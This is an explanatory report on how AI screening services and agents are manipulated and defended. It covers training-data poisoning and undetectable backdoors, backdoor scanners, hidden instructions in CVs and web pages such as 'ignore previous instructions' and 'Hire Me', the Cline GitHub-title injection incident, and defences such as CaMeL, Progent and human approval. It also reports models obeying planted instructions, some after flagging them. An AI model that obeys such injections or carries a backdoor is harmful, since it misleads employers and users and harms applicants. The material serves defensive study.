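The screening firm may adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues also poisoned this stage, teaching two models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. If the firm pools hiring records from all its customers, a small batch of bad records from one of them might be enough to affect the service for everyone. A small batch of bad ratings might do the same if the firm trains on recruiters' ratings of its scores. Souly and colleagues cite research in which poisoned ratings planted a backdoor.

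Many systems also search a store of documents and pass the most relevant ones to the model along with the question. An employer might keep its job descriptions and hiring policies there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with five malicious documents for each targeted question. The attack doesn't change the model, so the employer can undo the damage by deleting the documents, if it finds them. Some assistants also keep notes about their users between conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports experiments in which outside content made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories that could influence later conversations.

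Microsoft (2026) warns that a downloaded model file may contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as someone loads it. Conventional scanners can look for that. A separate risk is a backdoor in the model's parameters, which these scanners cannot recognise. Testing the model on arrival might not reveal a backdoor either, because fine-tuning can itself be the trigger, according to research cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). Such a model could behave well until the screening firm fine-tuned it for recruitment.

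### Backdoors that testing cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked what a buyer could learn by testing a model from a dishonest supplier. They imagined a bank that pays a company to train a model for loan decisions. The model is accurate, but the company secretly sells applicants instructions for altering a few trivial details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model always approves the loan. A dishonest employee of the screening firm could sell applicants a similar trick based on punctuation or spacing.

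The method relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a signature checker into the model. If the trivial details in an application form a valid signature for the rest of it, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. A blind guess at a 128-bit signature would succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a tester without the key, who can only submit inputs and read the answers, cannot feasibly find even one input that the backdoored model treats differently from the original. Seeing some doctored applications would not help the tester make new ones.

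Someone who could inspect the model's parameters might notice the checker. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for two simple types of model, even full access to the parameters and training data would not reveal the tampering. In these cases, the company follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from.

These results assume that testers have limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Modern encryption relies on similar assumptions. The results also assume that the attacker trains the model, which gives more control than an outsider has who can only slip documents into the training data. The proof about full inspection does not extend to today's language models.

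Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The paper proved that if ordinary training can learn the trigger rule from a certain number of examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. Experiments on four language models were consistent with the proof. But the defender needs access to the model's parameters and a representative set of inputs, each correctly marked as triggering the backdoor or not. A buyer with no reason to suspect a backdoor has no such set, so one that could be found in theory may still go unnoticed.

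### How well detection works

The largest public test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2024 round on language models, four teams' detectors perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones. Every backdoor in that round worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators ran the same detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and was little better than guessing in the worst case. An unreliable backdoor might still be enough for an attacker with many chances to use it. In an earlier round, on models that answered questions about a text, weaker backdoors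 made little difference to most detectors' performance.

TrojAI's detectors also raised false alarms, partly because clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that act like backdoors. Even when a detector correctly finds a backdoor, removing it completely without harming the model is still an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft to detect backdoored models. These models tend to memorise the poisoned examples in their training data, so the scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of that data and looks for suspicious strings. It then checks whether any of them makes the model ignore the rest of the prompt and give a nearly fixed answer. Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which makes the search easier.

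The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to AI News. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. The scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response. For backdoors that made models write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A trigger that is a topic may be even harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the memorisation idea, without the full scanner, on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 randomly generated texts had anything to do with that topic.

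A scan is worth running on a downloaded model because it may detect an attack that uses a fixed phrase to trigger a fixed response. A clean result is much weaker evidence that the model is free of subtler attacks. Scanning also requires the model's files, so a firm that rents a hosted model cannot do it.

### What the employer can check

The employer can detect general damage fairly easily. It can keep a few hundred CVs that its recruiters have already judged, run them through the service after every update, and check whether the scores have become less sensible. It can look for targeted errors by changing one detail at a time, such as the name of a university, but this only finds errors in details that someone thinks to change. Neither test is likely to find a backdoor. For most other questions, the employer depends on its suppliers and has to use its contract to require answers from them.

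| Question | Employer | Screening firm | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the service become less accurate? | Can test | Can test | Can test the underlying model |
| Has anyone tampered with the document store? | Can check documents it controls | Can check documents it supplies | Usually cannot see them |
| Whose records and ratings trained the service? | Knows only what it supplied | Should know | Knows only about its own training |
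| Is the model file unchanged, and has anyone scanned it? | Cannot check | Can check if it downloaded the model | Can check |
| Where did the original training text come from? | Cannot check | Knows what the developer discloses | Knows if it kept records |

The employer can also check the results. If a backdoor gives a weak applicant a top score, a recruiter who regularly reads a random sample of the highest-scoring CVs could notice that something is wrong without knowing anything about the trigger.

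## How often are deployed systems manipulated?

Researchers have found thousands of attempts to manipulate AI systems, in CVs and on web pages. It is much less clear how often these attempts work. Nobody knows, for example, how many manipulated scores a recruiter's checks would miss. There are few well-documented losses, and the surveys in which companies report attacks use categories too broad to show how often attacks succeed.

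### Hidden text in CVs

The best field measurement is the May 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues. They worked with hireEZ, a recruitment software company, which supplied 196,682 real CVs with names and contact details removed. About 83,000 came from a product that matches candidates to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The rest came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

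Their detector first searches each PDF for text that a person would not see, such as type smaller than 4 points or letters almost the same colour as the background. It then uses a language model to judge whether somebody hid each suspicious passage on purpose. The detector flagged 2,030 CVs, or 1.03 per cent. After checking a sample by hand, the group estimated that 86 per cent of the flags were right. The false alarms were mostly harmless leftovers, such as watermarks and decorative text. If that estimate holds for both collections, about 1,750 CVs, or 0.9 per cent, contained deliberately hidden text.

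Zhang and colleagues call their figure a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases, but they have little evidence on how many. They inspected 100 CVs that had passed both this detector and a second one, and found no hidden text. If 3 per cent of such CVs contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. The true rate could therefore be slightly below 1 per cent or several times higher.

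More than 90 per cent of the flagged CVs contained only hidden keywords or other professional content, such as lists of skills. Roughly 140 CVs, or about one in 1,400, contained instructions to the model, like the white line telling it to approve the candidate. An employer with 10,000 applications a year might therefore expect about 7 CVs with a hidden instruction.

Applicants were also hiding keywords before language models screened CVs. The detector found hidden keywords in CVs from 2019, when applicants were presumably trying to fool simpler software that matched keywords. In the applicant-tracking collection, the share of flagged CVs stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent until the end of 2023, jumped to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell back to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract mentions a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which fits the jump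 but not the later fall. In the candidate-matching product, the number of flagged CVs kept growing because applications grew faster than the share fell. Flagged CVs there were also about twice as likely to contain instructions as those in the older collection, so this part of the problem may be getting worse.

The study did not measure whether any of this worked. The CV data did not include hiring decisions, and the group chose not to test attacks on live screening systems, partly to avoid harming applicants. hireEZ has a commercial interest in the subject because it has built both detectors into its own systems.

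### Instructions on web pages

Web pages are easier to study than CVs because anyone can download them. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed the matches and kept the 12,075 that were addressed to AI systems. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000.

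They then added instructions found through two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387, and sorted them by purpose. The main purposes are listed below, with some instructions counted more than once.

| What the text tries to make an AI system do | Number found |
|---|---|
| Produce nonsense or endless output | 8,469 |
| Leave personal or copyrighted material alone | 4,093 |
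| Reveal that it is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Drop its task for another, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Run a harmful command, such as deleting a database | 157 |
| Give away confidential information | 13 |

Most of this manipulation has little to do with crime. Website operators had placed about four fifths of the instructions found in Common Crawl, and the main targets were programs that collect text from the web in bulk. An operator who tells such a program to return random numbers is manipulating an AI system, but may only want it to stop collecting the site's text. Only 48 of the instructions promoted a job candidate.

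Of the pages with an available copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained such an instruction at that time. This does not give a growth rate, because the sample excluded pages that had removed their instructions before October 2025.

To test whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate reached 8 per cent for small models that received only the plain text of a page, which gives no sign that part of it was invisible to human readers. For commercial models such as GPT, the rate was 0.6 per cent across all formats. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway. The models only wrote summaries, so the results are a poor guide to how an agent that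 can send emails or spend money would behave.

Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. It also found a small number of instructions to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments by individual website authors. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

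Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered Google's search and another by the security company Forcepoint, and described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. That wording is strong for a rate of one page in 124,000, but some of the traps are clearly criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

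An agent may meet instructions more often than once in 124,000 pages, because Khodayari and colleagues found higher rates on some kinds of site that an agent may visit often, including job listings and shopping. Searches of this kind also miss emails, private documents and most social media, as well as sites that show the instruction only to AI visitors. Someone who wanted to manipulate a particular company's assistant would probably email the company, and no public archive would contain that email.

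### Documented cases

Individual cases show what a successful attack can do, but not how common attacks are. One of the clearest cases is an attack on the makers of Cline, an AI agent that writes software. They keep their code on GitHub, a site where anyone can report a fault and choose the report's title, and they used an AI bot to sort the reports. According to the grith.ai blog, quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), an attacker wrote an instruction into one of these titles and the bot carried it out.

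The bot could not publish software itself, but it shared a store of temporary files with the automated process that released new versions of Cline every night (Willison, 2026). An attacker who controlled the bot could plant files there, wait for the release process to load them and steal the token (a kind of password) that the process used to publish.

On 17 February 2026, an unknown attacker used a stolen token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the user's computer. The release stayed available for about eight hours, and grith.ai put downloads at about 4,000. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) states that the rest of the package was unchanged and that the release delivered no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. The known harm was therefore unwanted software on users' machines, although the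 attacker could have installed something much worse. Cline might have prevented the attack. According to Willison, someone had already reported the weakness, and Cline failed to deal with it promptly.

Fraudsters have tried to manipulate an AI system that checks advertisements. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. Text hidden in the page's code was written to look like new system instructions, claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, and repeated the word "APPROVED". Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on an ad-checking system in use, although one of the article's headings calls this one a "bypass". If it did work, the people who bought the glasses would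 bear the loss, and the company running the check might never find out.

The recent examples involving office assistants and corrupted data are demonstrations by researchers. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that a single phishing link could have turned a ChatGPT tool for building workplace agents into a source of malicious agents. The same month, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described how four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, one of them by poisoning an agent's memory. These demonstrations prove that attacks on products people use are possible, but not that any criminal has tried them.

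Public accounts of criminals poisoning a company's training data, with a named victim and a known loss, are hard to find. Criminals may have easier ways to make money. Some may also have succeeded undetected, since a good backdoor gives the victim no reason to look for it.

### What companies report

Surveys might pick up attacks that never reach the news. The most widely quoted is IBM's annual study of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the study, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20 per cent of them reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications (IBM, 2026).

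The study covered only organisations that had suffered a breach, so this figure does not mean a fifth of all organisations. If one organisation in ten has a breach in a given year, a fifth of those would be 2 per cent of all organisations. IBM also reports that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", but this means criminals used AI as a tool, mostly for deepfakes and malware.

Some of the attacks on AI systems did not involve manipulation. The two most common causes were badly configured cloud services and compromised applications, plug-ins or connections between programs, each at 27 per cent. A thief who copies a company's training data from an unprotected server has attacked its AI system without making it misbehave. The category also includes model inversion, a privacy attack in which someone reconstructs training data from a model's answers.

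IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss from incidents involving prompt injection at $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. But only about 120 organisations reported any attack on AI, so the average for prompt injection alone may be based on a few dozen cases or fewer.

Of the organisations that reported an attack on AI, 92 per cent lacked proper AI access controls, meaning limits on who and what can use a model and its data. Only 40 per cent of all the organisations studied said they used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures measure the same thing, about half of the organisations without such an attack lacked the controls too. The difference is still large, and weak controls plausibly help attackers, but part of it could come from organisations looking harder for missing controls after an attack.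 IBM sells data security products and promotes them on the page with these figures.

In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, 32 per cent said their organisation had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the previous 12 months. Gartner did not limit its sample to organisations with a breach, so comparing its figure with IBM's does not show whether attacks are rising or falling. Respondents may also have differed in what they counted as an attack. A company could truthfully answer yes if its chatbot had received a single message saying "ignore your instructions", even if the chatbot did not comply. A company that never checks its logs would answer no even if it had been attacked.

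The survey's figure for deepfakes, 62 per cent, has a similar problem because it combines deepfakes that deceive people with those that exploit automated processes. A fake face that gets past an automated identity check manipulates an AI system, but a cloned voice that persuades an accountant to transfer money does not. Gartner sells advice on managing these risks, so it too benefits when they look large.

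### Do real attackers have the access that laboratories assume?

Some researchers argue that laboratory studies overstate the threat, because academic attacks often give the attacker access that an outsider would not have. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues tested this idea in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). From April to July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked on AI systems in industry about what outsiders could see, submit or change.

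Only 4.1 per cent of respondents said that outsiders could both inspect the model and send it inputs, which the strongest evasion attacks require. Another 34.6 per cent said that outsiders could send inputs and see the answers but not inspect the model. These outsiders often had few attempts. Many of the published attacks the group examined needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 per cent of respondents reported a limit in that range. Systems tended to allow no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

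Training data was even harder to reach, with 6.6 per cent of respondents saying it was open to outsiders. Most of the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with practice assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 per cent of the data, but few respondents drew that much of their data from public sources. The group concluded that every type of attack it studied was possible in some settings, but that researchers often overestimated what attackers could do. It suggested that this might partly explain why so few incidents had come to light.

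That criticism was fair for much of the research up to 2023, but it applies less well to later attacks. The survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it missed many of the systems most exposed to prompt injection. Cline's attacker needed only a public form with a title field. A job applicant can manipulate a screening service without querying it or seeing its parameters, because the employer asks for the CV.

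Poisoning may also need less access than Grosse and colleagues had reason to think. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to poison a model, a tiny fraction of 1 per cent of its training text. Also, 48.1 per cent of Grosse's respondents took a model from a third party and trained it further, so an attacker who poisoned that model would not need access to the company's own data.

The criticism still applies to success rates above 90 per cent, like many of those that Nasr and colleagues reported. Attackers in the field have used much cruder methods. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of text that a computer had optimised to fool a model. Every instruction they found was readable, and some were as simple as "Hire Me", so it would be wrong to assume that 90 per cent of them worked.

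Attackers may become more skilled or buy the skill from others. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint has seen criminals advertising indirect prompt injection tools by subscription on closed forums. The advertisements suggest that sellers expect to find customers, though they don't prove that the tools work.

### Why attacks go unseen

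To estimate the harm, an employer would need to know how many attempts it faces, how often they change a decision and what each wrong decision costs. The CV study provides a rough estimate of only the first. If an employer receives 7 CVs with hidden instructions in a year, anywhere from none to all of them might lead to an undeserved interview. There is no comparable count of manipulative emails sent to office assistants or of poisoned models.

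Successful manipulation often leaves no visible sign. A CV that scores 90 when it should have scored 50 looks like any other good CV. Cline's attacker, by contrast, published a new version of a public program, which anyone could compare with the previous one. Attacks with visible results are more likely to become known, so the public cases probably give a distorted picture of what attackers do.

Security software can miss the attempts too. Zhang and colleagues tried three general detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard found 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but only by flagging nearly all 10,000 CVs. The tools were at a disadvantage because they look for instructions, and most of the hidden text was keywords. The group's own detectors had also already caught all 100 CVs. Even so, an employer that relied on such a tool would have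 a very poor idea of how many applicants were hiding text.

People who run AI systems may not know how many attacks they miss. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50, and the researchers left the question out of their analysis because the responses were so uninformative.

The small number of public cases is weak evidence that manipulation is rare. Even a company that discovers an attack may keep quiet to protect its reputation, and the people harmed cannot report an attack they never hear about.

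An employer could check the CVs it receives for hidden text at little cost. Zhang and colleagues estimated that running their detector on about 200,000 CVs would cost $20 and take 75 hours of processing. The employer could then remove the hidden text from each flagged CV, have the service score it again, and see whether the applicant would still have got the interview.

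## Which safeguards limit the damage when a model can be fooled?

An employer cannot know in advance which CV will fool its screening model, but it can limit what the model can do if fooled. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so he wants designers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model. He adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Training and filters still make successful attacks rarer, but the design also has to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

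### Fewer powers, kept away from untrusted text

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. A CV screener needs to read one CV and return one score, and an ordinary program can send the invitations once a recruiter has chosen the candidates. Designers also have to look for indirect routes, such as the file store that Cline's bot shared with the release process. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that isolating an agent's tools also takes continuing work, since each new capability needs its own configuration.

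David C passes on a rule that when a model reads something a person wrote, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company cannot look up its customer records, so a model should not be able to either while it is reading the stranger's email. According to the news site The Record, the rule's proposer acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". For example, an assistant that reads incoming email to book meetings could no longer access the calendar.

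Another approach lets the system keep its tools but stops untrusted text from determining how it uses them. In CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as a date or an amount from the untrusted material. Ordinary software then runs the program. If a user asks the system to add up some invoices and email the total to an auditor, a line hidden in one invoice cannot add a step that sends the invoices elsewhere, though it might still falsify the total.

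CaMeL's developers reported no successful injections of the kind they designed it to stop, according to Narisetty and colleagues. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system, and its models processed nearly three times as much text. The design is poorly suited to tasks in which outside text has to influence the action, such as reading an email and adding any meeting it proposes to the user's calendar.

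Separation can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a system in which the first agents treated an injected instruction as untrusted data but passed it on in a message. The email agent's planning model read that message directly, and the agent sent private information to the attacker.

### Rules in ordinary code

Ordinary code can check a model's output against fixed rules that an applicant can't change by writing something in a CV. A CV-screening service might reject any answer that is not a whole number from 0 to 100. A payment system might refuse any account that is not on an approved list.

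In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026) compared a rule of this kind with other defences. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hidden instructions that contained three secrets, including an access token, and used the same model to run an automated attacker. The attacker made ten attempts per round and built on whatever had worked best. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, one with no defence.

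Five of the defences failed within 300 rounds, meaning that the model revealed most or all of what it was supposed to protect. A screen on incoming messages lasted 39 rounds, and an instruction never to reveal credentials lasted 49. The longest-lasting, which stated the security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt, lasted 277. None had failed completely after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them all look better than they were.

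Only the two configurations with an output filter had no recorded leaks, in a combined 15,000 attacks. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any answer containing a piece of the hidden instructions. Without the filter but with all the other defences in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. None of those leaks scored high enough to include a complete secret, so defences that fail alone can still be useful in combination.

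The test covered only the leaking of secrets, where the defender knows exactly which text to block. For undeserved scores or misleading summaries, the defender has no list of text to block. Both the filter and the scoring looked for exact matches, so they would have missed a secret that the model spelled out letter by letter, and the true number of leaks may not be zero. Most of the group work for Swept AI, a company that sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

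### Controls outside the model, under adaptive attack

Rules can also govern an agent's actions. The program Progent checks every tool call against a list of what the current task allows. A language model writes that list and can update it during the task, so an attacker could try to influence what the list allows.

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used a standard attack and then an adaptive one, which tried to get the rule-writing model to permit the malicious action by disguising it as a routine step that was already authorised. The table gives averages over three runs, and its last column shows how many of the user's own tasks the agent completed under the standard attack.

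| Type of task | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | User's tasks completed, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

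Progent stopped most attacks, but about one in nine still succeeded in the Slack tasks. With Progent, the agent also completed much less useful work and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The office tasks could not test Progent's security, because the agent ignored the injected instructions even without a defence. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, probably because its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. The researchers used a single handwritten template for the adaptive attack and did not try an attack that used only permitted actions.

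*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a stronger attacker, a language model that had six rounds to improve each attack and could see how often earlier versions had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the filter PIGuard stopped every static attack but let through 28.0 per cent of the adapted ones, while Progent let through 7.7 per cent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced useful work the most on four of the five models. Progent reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 7 percentage points when there was no attack. The much larger loss that Narisetty and colleagues measured may be due to the small model they used to write the rules.

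The wording of the user's request mattered as well. PIGuard let through 17 per cent of adapted attacks when the request spelled out the action, but 54 per cent when the user told the agent to follow an outside document, such as an online to-do list. In the second case, an injected instruction can look like another item on the list. This supports the view in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) that agents can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. The page is part of joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released in May with partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

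*INFUSE* (2026) tested adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL on agents that type commands on a computer, using five models. In nine of ten comparisons, the attack success rate was not clearly different from the rate with no defence. One likely reason is that a command line can do almost anything, so permission to use it rules out very little. The result applies only to these adaptations, but a buyer should not assume that a control that works for banking tools will work everywhere.

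Stricter controls also cause more false alarms and delay. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, Maiorano (2026) tested defences for a programming tutor whose students try to extract full solutions. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails stopped all 369 attacks but refused 16 per cent of legitimate questions and took about 1.5 seconds per query. Maiorano's own system refused no legitimate questions and took 2.5 milliseconds, but it let 46 per cent of attacks through. A bank could not accept that rate, but a school might, since a successful attack gives one student an answer.

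### Approval by people

Many agents ask a person before they do something risky, such as paying a bill or deleting files. This could stop an attack at the last moment, but people approve most requests. Users accept 97 per cent of the permission requests from Claude Code, a programming agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are presumably harmless, but Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing these requests with an automated check. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

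Reviewers were more careful in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed actions one at a time allowed 40 per cent of those that went beyond the agent's task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests.

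In one example from Hossain and colleagues, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A planted note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has little reason to refuse. The researchers designed a screen that repeats the user's original instruction and states the combined effect of the steps. Volunteers using this screen approved 24 per cent of unsafe requests. The typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and volunteers refused 14 per cent of legitimate requests, up from 8 per cent. A plain list of the earlier steps also reduced unsafe approvals, to 33 per cent, and the study was too small to show that the new screen was better than the list.

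Asking users for approval more often can make matters worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests keeping the strongest warnings for actions that are hard to undo.

### An illustrative calculation

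Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year on an agent that pays invoices, 1 per cent of them succeed, and each success costs the company $50,000. The expected loss is 200 × 0.01 × $50,000, or $100,000 a year. The company then requires a person to approve every action above $500. If the reviewers stop every bad action above that limit, each successful attack costs at most $500, and the expected loss falls to at most 200 × 0.01 × $500, or $1,000 a year.

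Real reviewers miss some bad requests. Let c be the share of these they refuse, and assume an attacker who is refused still takes $500. With two successful attacks a year, the expected loss is 2 × [(1 − c) × $50,000 + c × $500]. The table uses the refusal rates from the two studies, which involved other tasks, so the results are rough.

| Reviewers | Share of bad requests refused | Expected loss per year |
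|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | $1,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues, new screen | 76% | $25,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45% | $55,000 |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | $87,000 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | 5% | $95,000 |

Reviewers at a real company might do worse, because they would see about two bad requests a year among thousands of good ones. The $1,000 figure also assumes that each attack produces only one small payment. An attacker who gets the agent to make 100 payments of $500 takes the full $50,000 without needing approval. A daily cap on total payments, which ordinary code can enforce, would prevent this and also limit the cost of a careless approval.

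### The same order from two people

An approval is valid only if the person giving it has the authority to do so. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) examined this problem using four language models and synthetic CVs. One test message told the model to waive a mandatory qualification for a candidate and shortlist that person. The message is an attack if it comes from an ordinary recruiter, who may only assess candidates, but a valid order if it comes from an HR administrator with the authority to grant exceptions. A filter that checks only the wording cannot get both cases right.

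When the models were given only the hiring rule, they obeyed unauthorised orders about 65 per cent of the time. This fell to about 6 per cent when the application told the model who the user was and what that user was allowed to do, and to about 1 per cent when the system also marked the user's text to separate it from the system's own instructions. With both measures in place, three of the four models still carried out every order from an authorised user. Recruiters who typed that they were the administrator rarely succeeded, because the application supplied their real identity separately.

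Orders hidden in CVs were harder to stop. Without protection, three of the four models often obeyed them. A warning combined with marks throughout the CV text made two of those three obey far less often, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept obeying. The fall from about 96 per cent to below 6 per cent reported in the paper's introduction therefore cannot apply to every model.

Roy and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt. They mark text with Spotlighting, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. The marks and permission rules also work only if the model follows them, and Roy and colleagues want the application itself to enforce permissions for important actions. An employer could, for instance, have administrators grant exceptions through a button that only they can use, so that the model would never have to decide whose order to follow.

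### Redundancy

Redundancy, or adding a second check in case the first one fails, helps only if the two fail on different attacks. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the testers refused 143. Together they would have stopped 943, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 that the automated check missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116.

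A second model from another company may share the first one's weaknesses. Deep and colleagues found that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each revealed all three secrets when they had no added defence, although Anthropic's took far longer. A check that works differently is likely to add more protection. A screening service could, for example, score both a picture of each CV and its extracted text, then flag any large difference between the scores, because white text on a white background would affect only the text score.

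### Monitoring and recovery

Attackers often need several attempts to get an instruction right, so David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may be an early sign of an attack. He also suggests logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. To do this, the employer would keep the text the model received from each CV as well as the score. Such logs contain personal data, so the employer has to protect them.

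The model's stated reasons can also reveal an attack. Roy and colleagues found 93 cases in which an attack reversed a decision, and in all of them the model's justification contained a new error or contradiction. In one example, the model listed a missing qualification as met. A recruiter could notice this by comparing the stated qualifications with the CV. Roy and colleagues recommend recording the evidence, the model's assessment, any authorised exception and the final decision separately. Otherwise a reviewer cannot tell whether a candidate had the qualification or an administrator had waived it.

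Rollback returns a system to its state before the attack. It can restore an altered database record, but it cannot undo an attacker's copying of a file. A company can make more actions reversible by delaying them, for example by holding payments to new recipients for a day.

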